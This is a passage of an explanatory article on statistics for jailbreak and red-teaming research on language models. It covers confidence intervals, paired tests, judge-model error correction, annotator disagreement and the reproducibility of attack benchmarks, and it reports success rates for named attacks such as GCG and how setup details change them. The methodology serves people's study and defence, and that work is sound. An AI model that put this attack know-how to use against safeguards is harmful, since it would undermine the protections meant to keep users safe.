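In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured what happens when researchers ignore such relationships. Qiu gave a small language model sets of 100 school mathematics problems, drawn either from 100 different templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. The typical error in the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were about as wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

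Standard corrections work poorly when there are few groups. In Qiu's experiment, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85% with ten templates, because ten groups are too few to estimate well how much groups differ. Widening the intervals by a design effect estimated from other questions gave coverage of 93% to 98%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that, in small simulated tests, intervals with the usual correction for groups contained the true rate too rarely, while a Bayesian model that included the groups did well.

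The size of the correlation matters a great deal, and it varies from about 0.74 for Qiu's mathematics templates to about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Neither figure can be carried over to harmful requests, so the 0.5 used above is an assumption. If an attack paper publishes every verdict with the goal it belongs to, others can estimate the correlation.

A best-of-K rate has only one result per goal, so in the example with 50 goals, *n* is 50 even if the attack drew 500 responses. Related goals are still a problem for best-of-K rates, and a harder one to correct. When Qiu counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals covered the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates.

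### Comparing two attacks on the same goals

Suppose attack A succeeds on 34 of 50 goals and attack B on 28 of the same 50. Both succeed on 24 goals, both fail on 12, A alone succeeds on 10, and B alone succeeds on 4. The 36 goals on which both attacks have the same result provide no evidence about which is better, so an exact paired test uses only the other 14.

If the attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to four, in either direction, is

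$$p=2\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{14}=\frac{2942}{16384}\approx 0.18$$

A lead of 12 percentage points is therefore compatible with chance by the usual 5% standard. Arawjo recommends a less conservative version for small samples, the McNemar mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of about 0.12 here, so the conclusion is the same.

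A confidence interval for the difference makes it clearer that a *p* of 0.18 doesn't mean the attacks are equally good. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary goal where only A succeeds and one where only B succeeds, then applies a normal approximation. For these data, the interval runs from a 3-point lead for B to a 26-point lead for A. A may be far better than B, but the study was too small to establish that.

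Pairing narrows the interval because some goals are hard for every attack and others easy, and this shared variation cancels out. A normal interval that treats the 34 and the 28 as separate samples extends 19 points on either side of the 12-point lead, while the paired interval extends 14. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no additional questions. It does require the verdict for each goal, so a reader who has only the two percentages must use the wider interval.

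Researchers can also estimate in advance how many goals they need. If *δ* is the difference that they want to detect and *V* the variance of the paired results, Miller's formula reduces to

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the example, *V* is about 0.27, and reliably detecting a 12-point lead would take about 145 goals. Under different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

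The table applies these formulas to tests of different sizes. The last column assumes, as in the example, that two attacks disagree on 28% of the goals.

| Goals | 95% Wilson interval for a measured 64% | 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit after no successes | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% to 76% | 7.1% | 19 points |
| 100 | 54% to 73% | 3.6% | 14 points |
| 500 | 60% to 68% | 0.7% | 7 points |
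| 1,000 | 61% to 67% | 0.4% | 5 points |

A study with 50 or 100 goals can thus detect large improvements but will usually miss a 5-point improvement. If such a study reports a 5-point lead, chance is a plausible explanation unless the attacks' results differ on very few goals.

### Error bars and multiple comparisons

Charts often show error bars of one standard error on each side of a score, which many readers mistake for 95% intervals. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticises Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies for plotting standard errors, often without a clear label. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, was the only exception Arawjo had come across.

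Whether error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval can change what a chart seems to show. Suppose two attacks succeed on 72% and 56% of separate sets of 50 goals. Bars of one standard error run from about 66% to 78% and from 49% to 63%, so they don't overlap and the first attack looks clearly better. Yet a normal-approximation test of the difference gives a *p* of about 0.09, and bars showing 95% intervals would overlap.

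However, overlapping 95% intervals don't prove there is no difference. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a *p* of about 0.006, well below the usual threshold. A chart meant to compare attacks should therefore show an interval for the difference between them. Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets under each score, which is useful in a table because readers can calculate with it. If a chart shows the standard error, it should at least be labeled.

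A paper that compares many attacks has more chances to find a difference by luck. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, which can be paired in 28 ways. If all eight were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one of 28 tests would give a *p* below 0.05 is

$$1-0.95^{28}\approx 0.76$$

The comparisons share attacks and goals, so the real chance would be lower, though still well above 5%. The Šidák correction, which evalstats uses for intervals, brings the overall chance back to 5% by making each comparison stricter. With 28 comparisons, the threshold for each falls to about 0.0018. In the earlier example with 14 disagreements, a single test requires a split of at least 12 to 2. After the correction, A would have to win all 14, since 13 to 1 narrowly misses the threshold.

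Researchers can use a less strict correction if they decide in advance which comparisons matter. A paper that claims only that its new attack beats seven older ones needs seven comparisons, and a split of 13 to 1 would then be enough. Methods that account for the overlap between comparisons are less strict than Šidák, and Arawjo recommends two of them for *p*-values. None of these corrections helps if researchers tried 20 versions of their attack and reported only the best.

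Selecting the best result also inflates the reported success rate. If eight attacks each have a true success rate of 60% and researchers test each on a separate set of 50 goals, the highest measured rate will average about 70%. An ordinary confidence interval around that 70% does not correct for this selection.

Arawjo demonstrates the trade-off with eight prompts for a small language model that sorts customer-support messages, repeatedly drawing samples of 20 messages from a full set of 120. Picking the prompt with the highest score would have meant choosing a suboptimal one 43% of the time. Bootstrap intervals missed the true difference for at least one of the 28 pairs of prompts in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett-Price intervals, both with a Šidák correction.

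That caution makes it harder to rule out bad prompts when the sample is small. With 20 messages, the Bonett-Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% with 80 messages. A small test with many candidates will therefore often fail to identify a winner, which will disappoint researchers who hoped to publish one.

### Intervals around a biased rate

These calculations assume the judge's verdicts are correct. A standard objection is that an interval around a biased rate makes a bad measurement look rigorous. If eight of the 32 successes in the invented study were the judge's mistakes, the true rate would be 48%, which is outside the Wilson interval of 50% to 76%.

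Arawjo provides evidence that the problem is serious. In one constructed example, a judge scored written feedback out of 25 and favoured long answers. New instructions improved the feedback by 1.5 points but also shortened it. Over 60 items, the 95% interval from the judge's scores ran from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.98, so it excluded the true improvement. A researcher using these apparently proper statistics would have concluded that the instructions had little effect.

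A judge's scores can show a false difference even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference and counted how often the judge's scores produced a significant one. For yes-or-no verdicts, this false positive rate fell as agreement rose, but it could still reach about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers commonly describe values above 0.8 as "almost perfect". The simulations included strong biases that a given attack study may not have, but a reader cannot tell from a confidence interval whether the study has them.

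The objection is right that an ordinary interval understates the total uncertainty. Intervals that include judge error require reference labels. The ordinary interval is still useful because it gives the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect judge. If A's lead over B is within that range, the study has not shown that A is better, however good the judge is. A more accurate judge might show a clearer difference in the same responses, but the claim would then rest on the new verdicts.

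An interval can also rule out chance as the cause of a large effect. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, which used 100 goals, the measured attack success rate fell from 71% to 5% under SmoothLLM. The Wilson intervals are about 61% to 79% and 2% to 11%, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap. The defence could have failed to stop these attack prompts only if the judge's errors changed enormously between the two conditions, which a person could check by reading a few dozen responses.

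A result of zero is also informative because it contains no false positives. If a judge marks none of 100 responses as successful, only missed successes can make the result misleading. If the judge recognises at least 70% of real successes, the upper limit for the true success rate rises from 3.6% to about 5%. If it recognises only 10%, the limit is about 36%, and the zero is only weak evidence that the defence works.

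## The case for checking the judge against people and correcting for its errors

Other critics regard missing confidence intervals as the lesser problem. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that before researchers deal with sampling error, they must establish that a success rate measures what they want to know, because a precise estimate of something else is of little use. They say two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately. The quantities aren't comparable if one attack gets hundreds of attempts per goal and the other gets one. An unchecked judge can make the rates inaccurate, so Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack, and to correct the success rates if the judge's errors differ much between them.

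### How equally vulnerable systems get different rates

The argument that a shared judge ranks attacks correctly assumes that its true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* are the same for everything compared. It rests on the formula for the expected attack success rate when the true one-shot rate is *p*:

$$\mathrm{E(ASR)} = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which *t* and *f* differ between two systems, A and B. An attack truly succeeds on half of the goals against each system, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the expected measured success rate is 46% for A and 60% for B.

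When half of the responses are harmful, the judge's accuracy is (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2 and the measured rate is (*t* + *f*)/2. For system B, the accuracy is 0.8 and the measured rate is 0.6, so *t* − *f* is 0.6 and *t* + *f* is 1.2, which makes *t* 0.9 and *f* 0.3.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
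| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

Researchers could make this mistake even if they reported confidence intervals. Suppose they test each system on a separate set of 100 goals and measure attack success rates of 46% and 60%. The 95% interval for the gap of 14 percentage points runs from just above zero to about 28, so they would report a statistically significant difference between two equally vulnerable systems. With 1,000 goals each, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 18 points, making the false conclusion look even more certain.

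The size and direction of the bias also depend on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a judge with the same error rates as system B's. This judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. At 75% the false successes and the missed ones cancel out, so the judge can be roughly right about a strong attack. But if a defence reduced the true rate to 5%, the judge would measure 33% on average.

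### Recovering the true rate

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for *p*. With *m* as the measured rate, the result is

$$\hat p=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the apparent difference disappears.

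The correction can also produce impossible values. If the measured rate for system B fell to 20%, the formula would give −17%, because a judge with a false positive rate of 30% should label about 30% of responses harmful even when none are. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%. A clearly negative estimate still deserves attention, because it suggests that the judge's false positive rate is lower on these responses than on the ones used to measure its errors.

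*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. Its annotators had labelled only responses that a judge had already marked as successes, so the true and false positive rates were not available. In the example, this method would give 38% for system A and 45% for system B. It removes the false successes but doesn't add back the missed ones, so both estimates are too low, by different amounts.

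Precision also changes with the true rate of harmful responses. For system B's judge, it is 75% when half of the responses are harmful, but only 14% when one in twenty is. Researchers therefore can't measure precision on a strong attack and apply it to a weak one, even if the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses stay the same.

### What the correction costs

Researchers have to estimate *t* and *f* from reference labels, and this adds uncertainty. For *n* goals, *n*<sub>1</sub> labelled harmful responses and *n*<sub>0</sub> labelled harmless ones, Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance whose square root is

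$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

Suppose the researchers test system B on 100 goals and have labels for 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. These must be separate from the 100 test responses, because the formula assumes independent samples, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states in its own derivation. The standard error is

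$$\frac{1}{0.6}\sqrt{0.00240+0.00045+0.00105}\approx 0.104$$

The approximate 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 20 points. The interval for the uncorrected rate, 60% plus or minus about 10 points, just misses the true rate.

Most of the extra width comes from dividing by *t* − *f*. Even if the researchers knew the error rates exactly, the interval would still be plus or minus 16 points. With the same 100 labels, testing more goals can't bring the margin below about 13 points. If system A has its own 100 labels, the corrected difference between the systems is zero, plus or minus 29 points. The correction removes the false finding, but the study could detect only a very large real difference.

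Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for short tests. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses, 200 labels and a judge with the same error rates as system B's, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never did, except near the few true rates at which the judge's errors cancelled out.

People could instead label the responses to the 100 test goals directly. The researchers would then not need a judge, and the interval would be plus or minus 10 points. Correcting the judge's errors is worthwhile only if the judge can assess many more responses than people can, and is accurate enough for the extra responses to make up for its errors.

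Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge improves on human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged responses and equal accuracy on harmful and harmless ones. The judge must be at least about 85% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it helps only if the true attack success rate is between about 17% and 83%, so it would not improve the estimate for a defence that lets 5% of attacks through.

In the same study, none of seven existing judge models reached the required quality on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, another test of answer quality. Neither benchmark measures harmfulness, so it is still unclear which safety judges would qualify.

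### Testing a failure rate against a limit

A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to this question. Its test certifies the model only when the data would be unlikely if the true rate were at or above the limit, *α*. The usual tolerance is a 5% risk of certifying a model that should fail.

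People first label a small random sample of responses. The judge assesses the same sample, which gives estimates of *t* and *f*. The next step converts the limit into the rate that the judge would measure for a model exactly at the limit:

$$\alpha' = f+(t-f)\,\alpha$$

With system B's judge and a limit of 25%, *α*′ is 45%. The test then lowers this figure to allow for chance in both the judged responses and the labels:

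$$c=\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2\,t(1-t)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

Finally, the judge assesses a large set of *n* responses, and the model passes if the measured rate is below *c*. Fewer labels make the cut-off stricter, so a developer can't pass more easily by checking the judge less.

Suppose the judge assesses 10,000 responses, and people label 100 others, of which 20 are harmful and 80 harmless. The cut-off is then about 38%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 13%. A model with that true rate would pass only about half the time, even though the rate is well below the limit of 25%. In a similar test that used only the 100 human labels, a model with a true rate of 18% would pass about half the time, so this judge makes the test worse. A judge with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would raise that rate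 to 21%, so its 10,000 verdicts would improve the test.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of a wrong certification is at most 5% plus terms that shrink as the two samples grow. The guarantee is therefore approximate for small samples, and they warn that it may be less accurate with very few labels or when failures are rare. Failures are typically rare with strong defences, but a low limit reduces the problem because the formula multiplies the uncertainty in *t* by *α*². The false positive rate matters much more, and a strong defence produces plenty of harmless responses for estimating it.

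The experiments used two collections of toxic and hateful comments, and answers by Alpaca-7B, an older open model, taken from a dataset with human safety labels. The rate of wrong certifications stayed at about 5%. With a reliable judge, the test certified acceptable models considerably more often than a test using human labels alone.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the difference between the judge's and people's pass rates on the small one. If the judge passes 60% of the large set and 62% of the small set, and people pass 50% of the small set, the estimate is 60 − 12 = 48%. Feng and colleagues accept the lower statistical power of their own test because it shows which errors the judge makes, which helps developers choose a better judge.

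### Sharing one set of error rates

Researchers would need far fewer human labels if they measured a judge's errors once and used the result to correct the scores of every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this shortcut can make a comparison between models worse than no correction.

The reason is visible in the formula. If researchers apply the same *t* and *f* to both systems, the corrected difference is

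$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B=\frac{m_A-m_B}{t-f}$$

Dividing by *t* − *f* enlarges the whole measured gap, including any part caused by the judge's errors. In the earlier example, using system B's error rates to correct both systems gives 50% for B and 27% for A, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler uses the statistical name for *t* − *f*, Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes harmful and harmless responses equally often. Before trusting a corrected comparison, Fiedler proposes checking whether *J* is large enough for each model and whether it is nearly the same for both. In simulations where the true gap between the models was 5 points and *J* was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave estimates further from the true gap than the uncorrected rates did, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

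A case study with real models shows the same failure. Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has known correct answers. The judges decided whether each answer was right. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge. PPI++ is a refined version of prediction-powered inference.

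| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead. There was a warning sign in the first check, where *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's biology answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

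The mathematics results are more worrying because the checks looked fairly good. *J* was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant lead for the wrong model. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient. Systems A and B both have a *J* of exactly 0.6, for example, even though each error rate differs by 14 points between them, so researchers have to compare *t* and *f* directly.

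Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and *J* for every model, with intervals. If these look poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing the method that gives the preferred result. The study covers two subjects in detail and measures correctness, so it can't show how often such reversals occur in attack research, but the arithmetic behind the shared correction is the same there.

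### When people disagree about harm

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Feng and colleagues say that human disagreement is an obstacle to using their test for safety.

People agree well when the question is narrow. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), six annotators labeled each of 100 responses only as refusal or compliance, and their average Cohen's kappa was about 0.9. For *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts applied a written rubric to 100 conversations and gave identical labels to 91.

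Agreement was lower in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), where three people classified each of 1,000 items as safe, unsafe or uncertain. All three agreed on 726 items. On another 151, they split two to one between safe and unsafe. Some of the disagreement comes from the "uncertain" option, so the figures from these studies are not directly comparable.

Written guidelines help annotators agree. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), disagreement about one model's responses fell from around 8% to around 3% once the annotators had guidelines. Some differences reflected the annotators' backgrounds. One response explained that a man named Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was too busy being a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, but a North African annotator did not.

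Many attack papers do not define what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing models by attacking them. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

Even when researchers write down what counts as a successful attack, their definitions can conflict. Wan and colleagues counted steps towards a weapon as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, which excludes obvious jokes. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for an intention to comply and accepted partial compliance. An absurd news story written on request could be a failed attack under the first rule and a successful one under the second. The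 same judge, giving the same verdicts, would then have different error rates in the two studies.

Annotators also need to know enough to apply the rule. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

A correction based on human labels can't remove errors in those labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. At a true success rate of 50% these mistakes cancel, but at 2% people would label 6.8% of responses as harmful. The corrected rate would approach 6.8% as the study grew. Labelling errors are therefore most serious for claims that a defence has almost eliminated successful attacks.

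The judge is worth checking even when human annotators disagree about what counts as harmful, because its labels also depend on some definition of harm, often an unstated one. A corrected rate at least has a clear meaning, which is the share of responses that the annotators would call harmful under their rules.

### Why each attack and target model needs its own labels

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can be reused provided that its verdict depends only on whether the response is truly harmful. The labelled responses may then contain a different share of harmful ones than the test does. In their simulations, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased as that share varied from 25% to 75%, while prediction-powered inference and other methods did not.

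Attack research often violates the condition, because attacks and target models change the style, length and content of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suspect that attacks that append nonsense text to a request produce more confused responses, which some judges wrongly count as successful attacks.

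Wan and colleagues provide direct evidence that a judge's error rate can differ between target models. One person labelled 520 responses from each of two Llama models under the same attack, without seeing any judge's verdicts. The *HarmBench* classifier missed 16 of 26 real successes against Llama 3, but five of 22 against Llama 2. Most of the Llama 3 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. The numbers are small and depend on one annotator's rule, but error rates measured on Llama 2 would have been a poor guide to those on Llama 3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the type of request.

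Labelling every combination is expensive but sometimes affordable. Eight attacks on four target models make 32 combinations, so 100 labels for each would total 3,200. At the pace and pay assumed earlier, this would take one person about 53 hours and cost about $1,500.

The harder problem is finding enough harmful responses. If a defence lets through 5% of attacks, researchers would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen responses to find 50 harmful ones. They can reduce the work by sampling separately from the responses that the judge passed and those that it rejected. For system B, people would find that 75% of the passed responses and 12.5% of the rejected ones were harmful. Weighting these shares by the judge's verdicts gives the true rate:

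$$0.60\times 0.75+0.40\times 0.125=0.50$$

If the human labels come from the same attack and target model, this method does not assume that the judge's error rates carry over from elsewhere. The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can reuse old labels, which no longer matters once researchers have these new ones.

Successful attacks that the judge missed are hard to rule out. If people check 50 responses that the judge rejected and find none harmful, up to 7.1% of all rejected responses could still be harmful, by the Clopper-Pearson limit. A paper on a defence therefore needs more human labels for rejected responses, while for a paper on an attack, labels are more useful for the responses the judge counted as successes.

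Researchers also don't have to label the same number of responses for every combination of attack and target model. A paper that claims only that a new attack beats its closest rival on two target models has four combinations to check, which takes 400 labels at 100 per combination. The other attacks' success rates can remain uncorrected if the paper marks them as based on the judge's unchecked verdicts and draws no conclusions from small differences between them.

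## The case for runnable, shared implementations

Confidence intervals and human labels make individual studies more reliable, but other critics are more concerned with whether studies can be compared. Researchers who can't rerun an earlier attack can't tell whether their own success rate is higher because their method is better or because they set up the test differently. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that the field therefore risks "treading water". They want reviewers to value reproducibility above record success rates and to discourage the use of attacks without open code.

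### How much the setup can change a success rate

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack against one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and changed one detail of the setup at a time. With Meta's recommended chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins), the attack succeeded on 77% of goals. With the default template in Hugging Face's widely used library, it succeeded on 85%. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory, gave 71%, and leaving out the system message gave 47%. A goal counted as a success if the prompt from any step of the attack's search worked, so these are best-of-K rates.

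Beyer and colleagues give no intervals for these rates, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 100 goals, for example, the 95% interval around 77% would run from 68% to 84%. The drop to 47% would be hard to explain by chance even with 50 goals.

A careful researcher might choose any of the setups with a system message, and a paper might not mention which it used. Someone who quotes a rival's 71% from an older paper and measures 85% could report a 14-point improvement without having changed the attack.

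Differences in setup also cost money. Many researchers test only part of a public list of goals, and Beyer and colleagues found subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 goals, often with poorly documented selection rules. Testing a subset is cheaper for one group, but the next group must rerun every older attack on its own subset to make a fair comparison, so the field as a whole may spend more.

### How often benchmark code runs

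Benchmarks exist for other people to use, so their code ought to run. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did for 31 safety benchmarks from November 2022 to November 2024. Twelve dealt with jailbreaks, and the rest with prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) or hallucination (false statements by a model). Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the example scripts, with a limit of four hours per benchmark, and the study counted the better result.

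| Result | Benchmarks | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no code to run | 7 | 23% |

The headline figure is that 39% of benchmarks ran unmodified, but the denominator includes benchmarks without code. Of the 24 that had code, half ran unmodified and 21 ran eventually. Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of the repositories need modifications, which is too high because it counts benchmarks that had no code or never ran. Of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks, four ran unmodified and another four ran after repairs.

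Getting a benchmark to run took about two hours on average, even for testers who knew the field. The most common obstacles were mismatched software library versions and file paths that did not exist on the tester's machine. Only 16% of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide. Newer benchmarks were no more likely to run than older ones.

Chu and colleagues did not check whether scripts that ran also gave the published results. They also didn't try to run the code of the 382 papers on the same topics that they used for comparison. Only 44% of those papers had an official public repository, compared with 87% of the benchmark papers, so code for ordinary attack papers is probably harder to reuse than benchmark code.

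Two people may also repair the same code differently. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Six of those relied on the old commands without naming a version, or mixed old and new ones. One tester rewrote the commands following OpenAI's guide, while the other added code to make the old ones work or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks running, but Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs led to different success rates. Two papers could therefore report results on the same benchmark after running different code.

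The study also measured how widely other researchers adopted each benchmark, using citations per day as a proxy. Adoption rose with the prominence of the benchmark's best-known author (a correlation of 0.71). Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations than those without accessible code, but the comparison between code that ran and code that didn't was inconclusive.

Chu and colleagues found no significant link between adoption and code quality, which they measured mainly with automatic checks of style and maintainability. But with 27 repositories, a correlation must reach almost 0.4 to be significant even in a single test, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Code can also pass such checks and still compute the wrong quantity. The finding fits their explanation that peer review and citations give authors little reason to maintain their code.

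### Thirty attacks rebuilt in one harness

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared published success rates with those of rebuilt attacks. Its system uses AI agents to turn attack papers into programs for a shared harness. For 22 of the 30 attacks, the agents could also read the authors' code, but they did not run it, so even these 22 are reimplementations rather than reproductions.

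For each attack, Fang and colleagues picked one result from the attack's paper and matched that result's goals, target model and judge as far as they could. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and six of the 30 rates were off by more than ten points.

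Three of the printed differences (for QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill) do not match the rates beside them. Recalculating them from those rates leaves the mean at 0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9, so the errors have little effect.

Chance could account for much of a gap this size. The published rates average 84%. If two studies each tested an attack with that true rate on separate random sets of 50 goals, their results would differ by almost six points on average. A reimplementation tested on the same goals should differ from the original by less than that, so some of the disagreement is probably real, particularly for the six large gaps.

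The repair rule is a more serious weakness. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. The system kept the new version only if its success rate was at least as high as before. Attacks that overshot by 10 or 20 points got no such check. The repairs reduced the mean shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the overall mean would have been one to two points below zero.

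A rebuild can also differ from the original by succeeding too often. The SATA-MLM rebuild exceeded the published rate by 20 points, which Fang and colleagues attribute partly to stronger retries. Because the repair rule used the published rates as its target, the close average agreement does not independently confirm those rates.

For three attacks, Fang and colleagues also replaced the original papers' human judges with GPT-4o, so the gaps for those attacks reflect differences in both the code and the judges.

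Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original authors' code as a reference. Access to the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, compared with a published mean of 77.0%.

The table below shows the five attacks separately. Each rate without code is the rate with code minus the reported gain. The rates without code are approximate, because the individual gains average 20.8 points but the two reported means differ by 19.8.

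| Attack | Published | Rebuilt from the paper alone | Rebuilt with the authors' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ABJ | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| SATA-MLM | 68% | 53% | 88% |
| SATA-ELP | 48% | 54% | 64% |
| GTA | 100% | 51% | 100% |

Only GTA came closer to its published rate when the agents had the code. The other four moved further away, all above their published rates. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five for their large gains over the published rates, which makes results above those rates more likely. The results for the full set of 30 are similar, though they compare different attacks. The eight rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below their published rates and the other 22 averaged 2.0 points above, but the mean absolute gaps were similar, at about five and six points respectively.

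GTA is still a strong argument for releasing code. Anyone who rebuilt it from the paper would have measured about half the published success rate and might have concluded that the attack was weak or the paper was wrong. Without the code, they couldn't have known that the fault was in their own version.

### What combining studies requires

A meta-analysis combines several studies into one estimate. The simplest kind gives more weight to studies with smaller standard errors:

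$$\bar p=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\hat p_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}_j^2}$$

Suppose three papers test the same attack on what they all call the same model. They report 32 successes in 50 goals (64%), 41 in 100 and 72 in 100. The combined rate is 59%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 65%. The second and third results are both well outside this interval, so the combined rate is less precise than it looks.

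A standard check adds up the weighted squared distances from the combined rate:

$$Q=\sum_j w_j(\hat p_j-\bar p)^2\approx 22$$

If all three papers had estimated the same rate, *Q* would average about 2 and exceed 6 only 5% of the time. The papers must therefore have measured different things. Statisticians can allow for this by letting the true rate vary between studies, but that would only widen the interval. It couldn't show that, say, the first paper tested an older version of the model, the second used a stricter judge and the third allowed ten attempts per goal.

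With saved responses, one judge could assess all three studies, or people could label a sample from each, which would remove the difference between judges. Even records like those of *JailbreakBench* may not be enough for a best-of-K rate. In the example Chao and colleagues print, the attack made 30 queries for one goal, but the record contains only one response. If a stricter judge rejects that response, nobody can check whether another would have passed. The benchmark also cuts responses off after 150 tokens by default, so a new judge can't see how they would have continued.

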